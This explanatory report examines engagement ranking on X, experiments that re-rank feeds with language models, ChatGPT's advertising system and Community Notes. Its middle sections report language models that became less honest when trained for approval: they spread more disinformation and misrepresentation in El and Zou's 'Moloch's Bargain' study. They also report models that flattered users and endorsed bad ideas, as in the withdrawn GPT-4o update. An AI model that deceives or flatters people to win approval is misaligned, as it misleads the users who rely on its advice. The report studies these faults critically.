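The sum can include viewing time, like any other reaction. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's predictions in April 2023 included whether the user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

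The company predicts the probabilities, but it sets the weights by judging how much each reaction is worth. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives Twitter's 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The example below shows how these weights would rank two invented posts, an angry attack on a politician and a clear explanation of a new tax.

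| | Weight | Angry post | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 13.5 | 4% | 1% |
| Chance of a repost | 1.0 | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 5% | 20% |
| Score | | 0.585 | 0.265 |

Suppose 30% of users say they want more posts like the angry one, and 70% say they want more like the explanation. The angry post still ranks first, because the score doesn't include those answers. In August 2026 X published new weights, which give a reply a weight of only 5. With these weights, the angry post would score 0.245 and the explanation 0.18, so the angry post would still rank first. The explanation would rank first only if the weight of a reply were below about 2.8.

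The real formula also subtracts points when the model predicts negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that this penalty had a high weight in 2023, so users could improve their feeds by giving negative feedback. Users then have to do most of the work of correcting their feeds.

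It is unclear whether replies deserve a lower weight. Li and Gao treat them as a sign of thought, since writing one takes more effort than clicking a button. They compared tweets from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, and found that replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% for high-credibility sites. But Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a study of 715 X users found people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, and that the feed amplifies posts that clash with their values. Both findings can be true, since a reply may be a careful correction or an insult, and the formula gives both the same weight.

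Changing the weights may therefore achieve little. Li and Gao simulated the 2023 system with 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them increased the advantage of low-credibility tweets. X's new weights made no significant difference. A rule that withheld a tweet's whole score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better, cutting the share of exposure going to low-credibility tweets by up to about 8%. But the simulated users did not adapt to the rule, and real ones might learn to provoke replies.

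### What engagement ranking does to people

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed 806 American users with what they would have seen without it. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of them in random order.

The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of ratings among the recent tweets). They were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each, and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents, by 0.17.

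Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. So the ranking did worst on politics, the subject that matters most for public decisions. X appears to have kept the same tendency. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found toxic content 39.2% more common in the For You feed than in the chronological "Following" feed, and polarising content 32.3% more common.

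People who see a more hostile feed do not necessarily become more hostile themselves. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed for up to three months. Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. The feeds changed substantially, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on polarisation and other political attitudes as robustly null.

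Gauthier and colleagues found a possible reason in an experiment in the summer of 2023. They paid active X users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Some had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching it on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching it off changed none of these attitudes. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters.

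The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. If so, experiments that only remove an algorithm can miss the effects it has already had. The evidence comes from one platform in one summer, and the 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed may not be typical, because they had rejected X's default. Still, the feed seems to have changed which problems people thought the country should deal with, which is especially relevant to collective decisions. Most other experiments have instead measured how people feel about each other.

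### Re-ranking posts with language models

Removing a feed's ranking algorithm is a crude test of its effects, because a chronological feed can also be full of abuse. Language models make a more precise test possible because they can judge what a post says. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on X without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the work in 2025.

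Participants installed a browser extension that re-ordered their For You feed in about three seconds. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for partisan violence. For one group, the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. Another group saw extra posts of this kind. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

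The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with the changes active for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. They rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

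Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.1-degree effect to three years of rising hostility in American society. The comparison makes the effect sound more durable than they could show, because they measured it a day after the experiment ended. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

They also found no significant change in engagement, which would be good news for platforms. However, people with the calmer feed liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That difference could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss of about a sixth of likes, which a company would care about.

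Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test. For six months around the 2024 US election, their browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each participant had either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

- The first moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- The second did the same but also moved insults and outrage down.
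- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to value. This is a form of bridging, which means favouring content approved by people who usually disagree with each other.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

Together, the alternative rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own side. Only the second and fifth rankers had a significant effect individually. Participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The increase on X is evidence that a platform's existing ranking is not necessarily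 the best one for its business.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The extra news made up as much as 15% of the feed but did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news, so a feed can apparently make people a little less hostile without preparing them any better to make decisions.

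Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed. Their extension could not change feeds on phones, and people who post had no reason to write differently for a few thousand readers. If they did adapt, they might become more constructive, as the researchers hope, or they might just learn which phrases a classifier counts as compassionate.

Both experiments also depend on someone's view of what is harmful. One of the eight attitudes in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues was opposition to cooperation between the parties, which a person may hold after careful thought. Requiring a post to express four of the attitudes makes the system less likely to move it down the feed for that opposition alone, but any platform using the method would have to justify its list of attitudes.

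### Would the harm arise without ranking?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, doubt that ranking algorithms are the main problem. They simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on an American election survey. The users could post about the news, repost other users' posts and follow each other.

The users soon sorted themselves by party, and about 92% of follows were within the same political group. One tenth of posts received 90% of all reposts, and strongly partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11. The proposed cause is a feedback loop in which people repost what provokes them, and reposts bring the post's author new followers, who repost in turn.

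Larooij and Törnberg say that this happened without a recommendation algorithm, but half of every timeline consisted of heavily reposted material from accounts the user did not follow, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The version that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test. Attention became much more equal in that version, and the Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and near 1 when a few have nearly all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Sorting by party did not decrease, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. The simulation therefore supports the objection for political sorting but suggests that ranking caused much of the inequality.

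Simulated users are weak evidence for either conclusion. A language model given a Republican's profile may act out a stereotype and follow fewer Democrats than a real Republican would. Repeating the simulation with two other models gave similar results, but this is limited support because different models often share the same errors. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point. They matched the simulation to broad patterns on real platforms but did not fit it closely to data.

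Gauthier and colleagues' experiment with real people gives some support, because there too a change in whom users followed had lasting effects, although an algorithm started the process. Simulations may be more useful for deciding what to test. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses them to compare interventions before trying any on people, since field experiments are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

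### Choosing what to rank for

Every user supplies engagement data at no extra cost, and engagement helps keep free services in business. It also gives a platform some indication of what people want, as the slight overall preference in Milli and colleagues' audit suggests. But a platform cannot tell from engagement alone whether a post interested or irritated someone.

A platform could instead ask people what they want to see. YouTube has long used surveys in its ranking, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024). Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by keeping the ten tweets that each user had rated highest out of about twenty. The feed contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common. Favouring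 the less hostile of equally rated tweets largely avoided the problem, so a platform could combine what users want with a limited social aim.

Bridging tackles division more directly, and results from Stray and colleagues show that some versions can work on real platforms. However, the ranker based on predicted approval from both parties had no significant effect of its own on polarisation, and it reduced time spent on X. It used a language model to predict what average Democrats and Republicans would approve of, whereas X's Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts, uses ratings from actual people. Bridging also has a political drawback, because a complaint that only a small group recognises so far may never win approval from both sides, however justified it is, and so may never reach the people who could act on it.

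The remaining option is to let users choose their own ranking. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that users could set weights on values, such as those in a standard psychological list, and get feeds that reflected them. This avoids giving everyone one company's idea of a good feed, but it may only show people what they already like. Many people will never choose. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling, yet 76% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' American experiment had been using X's default feed. Those who do choose still depend on whoever wrote the ranker. *Paper Skygest* (2026) found that on the social network Bluesky, a post's position strongly affected how often people liked or reposted it, even in a feed they had chosen.

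| Ranking goal | Who would pay | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Advertisers pay for the service; users and the public bear any harm | Users value the posts less than those in a chronological feed; hostile posts gain reach |
| Stated preference | The platform, through surveys and perhaps lost viewing time | Opponents' posts disappear while hostility towards opponents stays common |
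| Bridging | The platform; also groups whose concerns others do not yet share | Minority issues lose reach; people become friendlier but no better informed |
| User-chosen ranker | The ranker's developer or a public funder; users spend time choosing | Few people leave the default; a handful of rankers serve almost everyone |

Outsiders can measure some of these signs with browser extensions and surveys, but they also need to know what the platform is running. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 code depended on something missing from the release. X had also added a layer in which Grok, its own language model, could give posts labels such as spam or low quality, which other parts of the system could use to filter and rank them. The code did not define the labels, and because the layer was off by default, nobody could tell from the code whether X was using them. A list of weights,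 like the one X published in August 2026, does not explain why a model labels a post low quality, so Bekavac and Mayer want platforms to disclose the instructions they give the model and how often each label is wrong.

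## Whether AI assistants will compete for attention as social media did

An AI assistant seems to offer an alternative to social media feeds, because it answers the user's question and the user can then close it. The main argument against this hope is that assistants are expensive to run, so their owners need revenue, and they earn more when people use assistants heavily and when assistants influence what people do. According to this argument, companies train their models towards whatever earns revenue, so assistants end up designed to hold people's attention whether or not this serves them, instead of helping them think.

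Before ChatGPT carried advertising, the columnist Ezra Klein similarly argued in The New York Times' *Beyond the ‘Matrix’ Theory of the Mind* (2023) that the internet has failed to deliver the expected gains because it also distracts people. Someone told in 1970 that a tool would give most of humanity nearly all recorded knowledge would have expected people to become collectively smarter and economies to grow faster. Yet productivity now grows about half as fast as in the 1950s and 1960s. Gloria Mark, who studies how people use computers, found that they stayed on one screen for an average of 2.5 minutes in 2004. By 2023 her figure was about 47 seconds.

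Klein expected AI to repeat the pattern. He thought it would spread fastest where mistakes do not matter, as in entertainment and artificial companions. It would also produce more text than anyone could read, until people used one chatbot to lengthen a message and another to summarize it. People who let AI read and draft for them would miss the ideas they would have had while doing it themselves.

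The productivity figures are weak evidence, because productivity growth in the United States slowed in the early 1970s, long before most people had the internet. Klein's suspicion that unreliability would hold assistants back from serious uses also looks wrong now. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* describes them as comparing options and making decisions. But even a perfectly reliable assistant could distract people by keeping them talking for longer than they need.

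### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing power, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week that October, a reported 35 million, or about 4%, paid for its Plus or Pro plans. Most of the others cost money to serve and brought in little.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October the ads ran in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales. Even the higher rate would be less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026.

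ChatGPT shows advertisements to adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the software chooses one. It turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for advertisements that match. A language model interprets the chat and selects candidate advertisements. Other software checks their relevance, removes duplicates and applies policy rules and budgets. An auction then determines which one is shown and at what price. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears in a labelled box below the answer.

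Instead of buying exact keywords, advertisers write a "context hint" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant, and set a maximum bid. The company's guide for advertisers, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends starting at $3–$5 per click. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) describes the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, the software ranks advertisers by bid multiplied by relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's total. For example, in a conversation about planning a dinner, a meal-kit company might bid $3 with a relevance of 0.8 and a bank $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The meal-kit company wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 for a click.

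OpenAI announced its principles before the test, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under these principles, advertisements do not influence answers, advertisers do not see conversations, and users can turn off personalisation. OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The separation between advertisements and answers is partly technical, since the advertising system has its own services, models and code. By default, the chat model cannot see which advertisement a user got, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

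For public decisions, OpenAI's most important advertising rule is that it places no ads near conversations about politics and currently accepts no political ads. A campaign therefore cannot buy an ad under a question about an election.

These rules address the risk that an advertiser pays for a favourable answer. They do less to prevent OpenAI itself from training the chat model to bring in more advertising revenue. A model that ended every answer with a tempting follow-up question would create more places for advertisements, and each advertisement could still be clearly labelled and kept outside the answer. Only the promise about time spent covers this case, and outsiders cannot see the training targets that would show whether OpenAI is keeping it.

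Advertising formats are also changing. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Two weeks later, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, it announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an advertisement chat with an agent that the advertiser pays for. ChatGPT's own answers may stay independent, but users now get sales talk in the same conversational form as advice.

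### What each way of paying rewards

Advertising rewards somewhat different things on an assistant and on a feed. A feed can show another post at almost no cost, so a longer session is nearly always good for business, whereas every answer from a language model uses noticeable computing power. Advertisers on ChatGPT can pay for views, but by August 2026 they were paying for clicks in most campaigns or using bidding aimed at outcomes such as purchases. A short conversation in which someone decides to buy a mattress may therefore earn the company more than an hour of chatting about films. If advertising distorts assistants, it may do so more by steering people towards decisions that advertisers will pay for than by keeping them online.

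A flat subscription gives a company a reason to want less use, because the fee stays the same while each extra message adds to its costs. But the company still needs subscribers to renew. People renew a service that helps them, but also one they have come to depend on or that makes them feel clever, so removing advertisements does not remove the reason to please them. Charging by usage, as companies do when they sell access to software developers, brings back the reason to want more use, although a business customer sees the bill and can look for something cheaper.

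Subscriptions also exclude people who can't afford them. eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* quotes Altman making this point about a rival: "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people." If only people who pay get an assistant without commercial pressure, a society that consults assistants before making decisions will have two classes of adviser. OpenAI partly addresses this with a free option without advertisements, but it allows fewer messages and lacks some tools, such as image generation. According to *LLM Ads Explained*, Google and Microsoft place advertisements in their AI products, while Perplexity, an AI search company, has stopped doing so.

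Companies need revenue, but it does not have to come from attention, and most of OpenAI's revenue does not come from advertising. The argument that AI assistants will compete for attention as social media did therefore depends on what happens when a company trains a model on its users' reactions.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, El and Zou trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024.

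The audience consisted of 20 invented people with different biographies, all played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each of them read two versions of a message, wrote down some thoughts about both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce more like it. They discarded the other version.
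- In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 people had thought. The hope was that it would learn which parts of a message had worked.

Neither method rewarded a model for lying, and the models were instructed to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The table shows the results for text feedback.

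| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.91% | 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.69% | 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.70% | 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in a post | 1.60% | 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
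| Disinformation in a post | 1.66% | 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% means that the audience preferred the trained Qwen's posts to the untrained model's in 57.5% of direct comparisons, 7.5 points above an even split. Nobody measured clicks or time spent. The 188.6% is a rise in disinformation from about one post in 60 to one in 21. One example of this disinformation was a post about a bombing in which the trained model gave the number of dead as 80, when the article said at least 78.

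Llama's posts also became 2.4 points more popular, but contained less disinformation than before. The election result in the abstract combines a 4.9% gain in votes, from Llama after text feedback, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. Qwen's vote gain with that method was 2.4 points.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Populism and misrepresentation again rose, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Every comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the audience's taste, could account for part of any change.

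At least some of the gain in appeal carries over to people. When human participants compared product descriptions, they chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Human readers might also punish falsehoods that simulated readers miss, because they can draw on what they know, but El and Zou did not train on human reactions. Their study, presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest without anyone intending it. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the audience, so the study does not establish how much truthfulness is generally lost for a given gain in popularity.

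When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they met no comparable restriction on the sales or social media tasks.

### Training a model to please its user

An assistant's audience is the person it advises, so the likely fault is sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user. It can grow out of a very small preference. Suppose raters see one answer that goes along with a user's mistake and another that corrects it, and 55% of them prefer the first. A common training method turns this into a difference in reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the idealised case, training then multiplies the model's original odds of going along by

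e^(0.2/β),

where β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the odds were even at the start and β is 0.1, the model ends up agreeing with the mistake about 88% of the time. No rater wanted a flatterer, and 45% of them preferred the correction.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Small user trials had looked good. In this case a reward changed how a real product behaved, although the reward was users' approval rather than money.

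The episode also shows that a company can reverse course and use training to reduce sycophancy when it decides to measure the problem. As *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the model's technical safety report, documents both the withdrawal and a new training reward aimed at sycophancy. There, OpenAI reported that sycophantic answers had become 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

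The harm to users is easiest to see in quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The findings on repair and reuse are stated intentions, and the researchers did not check whether participants later apologised or used the model again.

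An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because the sycophantic model's answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This omission may matter more for public deliberation than the flattery itself. Two neighbours in a planning dispute could each consult an assistant, hear little about the other's reasons, and arrive at the meeting less ready to compromise.

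Researchers can test a model for sycophancy by giving it the same conflict from both sides. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test called ELEPHANT from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They found that models told both sides they were not at fault in 48% of cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapted the test for newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and gave each model the same prompts through the app that ordinary users see and through the direct connection that developers use. The results differed. Most researchers find the developers' connection more convenient, so they may be measuring a somewhat different product from the one the public uses.

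*Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This casts some doubt on Perlmutter's hope that training for goodwill would improve public discussion. Developers would need to check that a model trained to be kinder still corrects people.

### Switching, measuring and filtering

Defenders of the industry can point out that users are free to choose a rival, pay for a plan without advertisements, or accept fewer free messages. This competition works well against faults that annoy people, such as intrusive advertisements or flattery so crude that users make fun of it, but badly against faults that people enjoy. Users who trust a sycophantic model more, as participants in the experiments did, may switch to it. Leaving also becomes harder once an assistant has stored months of a person's conversations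 and preferences.

Companies could also train on delayed ratings, for example by asking a random sample of users a month later how advice about a purchase or a quarrel turned out. Some users would not reply, and others would not know what would have happened with different advice, but even a noisy measure would penalise answers that feel good only at first.

OpenAI's published measures are less useful. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that advertisements had no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed them. This is reasonable evidence that people tolerate the advertisements, but it is weak evidence about capture. Sycophancy raises trust, so an assistant's trust score could improve while the assistant became worse at helping people think.

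The most hopeful reply is that a personal assistant could protect its user's attention by reading their feeds, newsletters and group chats and passing on only what they asked for. The browser extensions that Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues built already re-order feeds without the platforms' help, though in those experiments the researchers chose the goal. An assistant could instead take instructions from each user in ordinary language, for example to show the best arguments against a proposed bypass and leave out the insults.

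But then the assistant decides what its user notices, and any commercial pressure on it affects everything the person reads. Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' stated preferences, and it mainly removed posts by political opponents. A sycophantic filter would probably make the same mistake. El and Zou expect that once AI agents shop for people, sellers will train their own models to appeal to those agents instead of to people. Publishers and campaigners would have the same reason to write for the filter. Klein's point about reading also applies here. A filter saves time on fifty near-identical messages, but someone who reads only the summary of a long court ruling loses the thoughts they would have had while reading it.

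### What capture would look like

Researchers could test whether advertising influences an assistant's answers by sending the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements. They could count how often the assistant recommends buying something, or invites another message after it has fully answered the question. OpenAI's free option without advertisements allows a fairly well-controlled comparison, provided the researchers check that both accounts use the same model. A clear difference would be strong evidence that advertising had influenced the answers.

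Finding no difference would prove much less, because if OpenAI trains one model for everybody, a change that suited advertisers would affect every account, including paid ones. Researchers would have to compare successive versions of the model over several years, preferably alongside models from companies that carry no advertising. It would be a warning sign if ratings and return visits kept rising while accuracy, or users' later opinion of the advice, stayed flat or fell. Regularly testing the public app with both sides of the same dispute would show whether sycophancy was also growing.

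AI companies hold the most direct evidence. An auditor could check whether messages per user, return visits or advertising revenue count towards a model's reward, or help decide which version a company releases. The auditor could also ask for cases in which a company released a version that people used less because it served them better. If there were none after several years, it would be fair to conclude that the company puts usage ahead of serving people well whenever the two conflict.

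## Establishing shared facts

People who disagree about a tax can still bargain over it, but not if one side thinks it raises ten times as much money as the other side thinks it does. AI can help people settle such facts by writing notes that every reader sees under a misleading post, answering someone who asks whether a claim is true, and working in the background to trace where claims come from and record who has been reliable. Notes and checks on request are already common on X, while the background tools are mostly still proposals.

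### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter began Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with a form of bridging. Their model predicts every rating as

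r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a constant for people's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, and iₙ is the helpfulness of note n. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it raises the prediction when the two match and lowers it when they clash. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce everyone's ratings, without any information about their politics, so people who keep agreeing end up with similar viewpoints. On X, these viewpoints largely follow the division between left and right. X shows a note to everyone if iₙ passes a threshold.

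Suppose the constant and the threshold are both 0.4. Ten equally lenient people rate two notes. Eight of the raters have a viewpoint of −1 and two have a viewpoint of +1.

| | "Helpful" from the eight | "Helpful" from the two | Total | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided favourite | 8 | 0 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note liked across the divide | 6 | 2 | 80% | 0.125 | 0.475 |

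The favourite has an average rating of 1 from one side and 0 from the other. The midpoint is 0.5, only 0.1 above the constant, and the note's viewpoint accounts for the rest. The other note has averages of 0.75 and 1. Its midpoint is 0.875, so its helpfulness is 0.475 and it passes. Both notes have the same number of votes. Another hundred supporters from the larger camp would not help the favourite, because that side's average is already 1.

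The real software also pulls a note's score towards zero when the note has few ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) shows that this works much like adding a fixed number of extra ratings worth zero. With two such ratings, the successful note above would score 4.75 ÷ 12, or just under 0.4, and X would not show it yet. After twenty real ratings in the same proportions, it would score 9.5 ÷ 22, or 0.43, and X would show it.

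Goyal and colleagues also point out that, after adjusting for viewpoint, the model gives a careless or dishonest rater as much weight as a careful one. It is especially vulnerable to newcomers because it assigns them a viewpoint near zero until it has enough of their ratings, so a partisan with a new account looks neutral. They propose giving more influence to people whose past ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, fit the quality estimated from all the ratings. In data from the six months before the 2024 US election, this version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on heavily rated notes.

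"Accuracy" here can only mean consistency with other ratings, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. The formula does not include a measure of truth. The method works to the extent that people who usually disagree approve of the same note mainly when it is right.

### What notes achieve

There is some evidence that they do. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, but the study was independent of them. Medical notes are a favourable test, though, because medical claims often have an authoritative source that both sides can look up. The study also predates AI-written notes.

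The evidence on sharing is less consistent. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), one research group found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, but found no effect on engagement with misinformation in a later analysis.

Delay may explain part of the conflict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by a post's half-life, roughly when it has had half the attention it will ever get. If a note arrives after 80% of the reposts and cuts the rest by 46%, the total falls by about 9%. Most misleading posts never show a note at all. In 91% of cases where someone proposed one, X never displayed any.

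The same review links some of these failures to the bridging rule itself, because accurate notes are less likely to pass on polarising subjects such as national elections. The rule stops one party from imposing its version of the facts, but it also lets a party's supporters block notes on facts they reliably reject, including on questions where a divided public most needs them.

### AI writes the notes and people rate them

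*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models should write notes, but that only people should rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. Outside developers can run an AI writer if it passes checks on 50 trial notes, which test whether the links work, whether the notes are abusive and whether they stick to the claim without adding opinion. X then sets the writer's daily limit using a score, which is the number of notes raters approve minus the number they reject, divided by the total. A writer scoring 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one scoring 20% may publish 500.

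The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to the Community Notes team. It works in five steps:

1. It collects posts on which users have requested a note or asked a question such as "@grok is this true?".
2. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. In the largest of the four feeds, it discards 83% of them.
3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then draft a note or decline to write one.
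4. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve, or whose sources do not support them. For a claim that a picture is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same picture.
5. After publication, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 this program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, no person had proposed one, so many of the AI notes seem to fill gaps. AI's share of visible notes grew quickly. In an earlier count in the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of them each day. By May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3%.

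In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested whether AI notes are as good as human ones, using their own AI writer, which wrote 1,614 notes over three months. X showed 13% of these notes and 18% of the human notes on the same posts. The gap may reflect timing, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. Human notes usually came first and gathered far more ratings.

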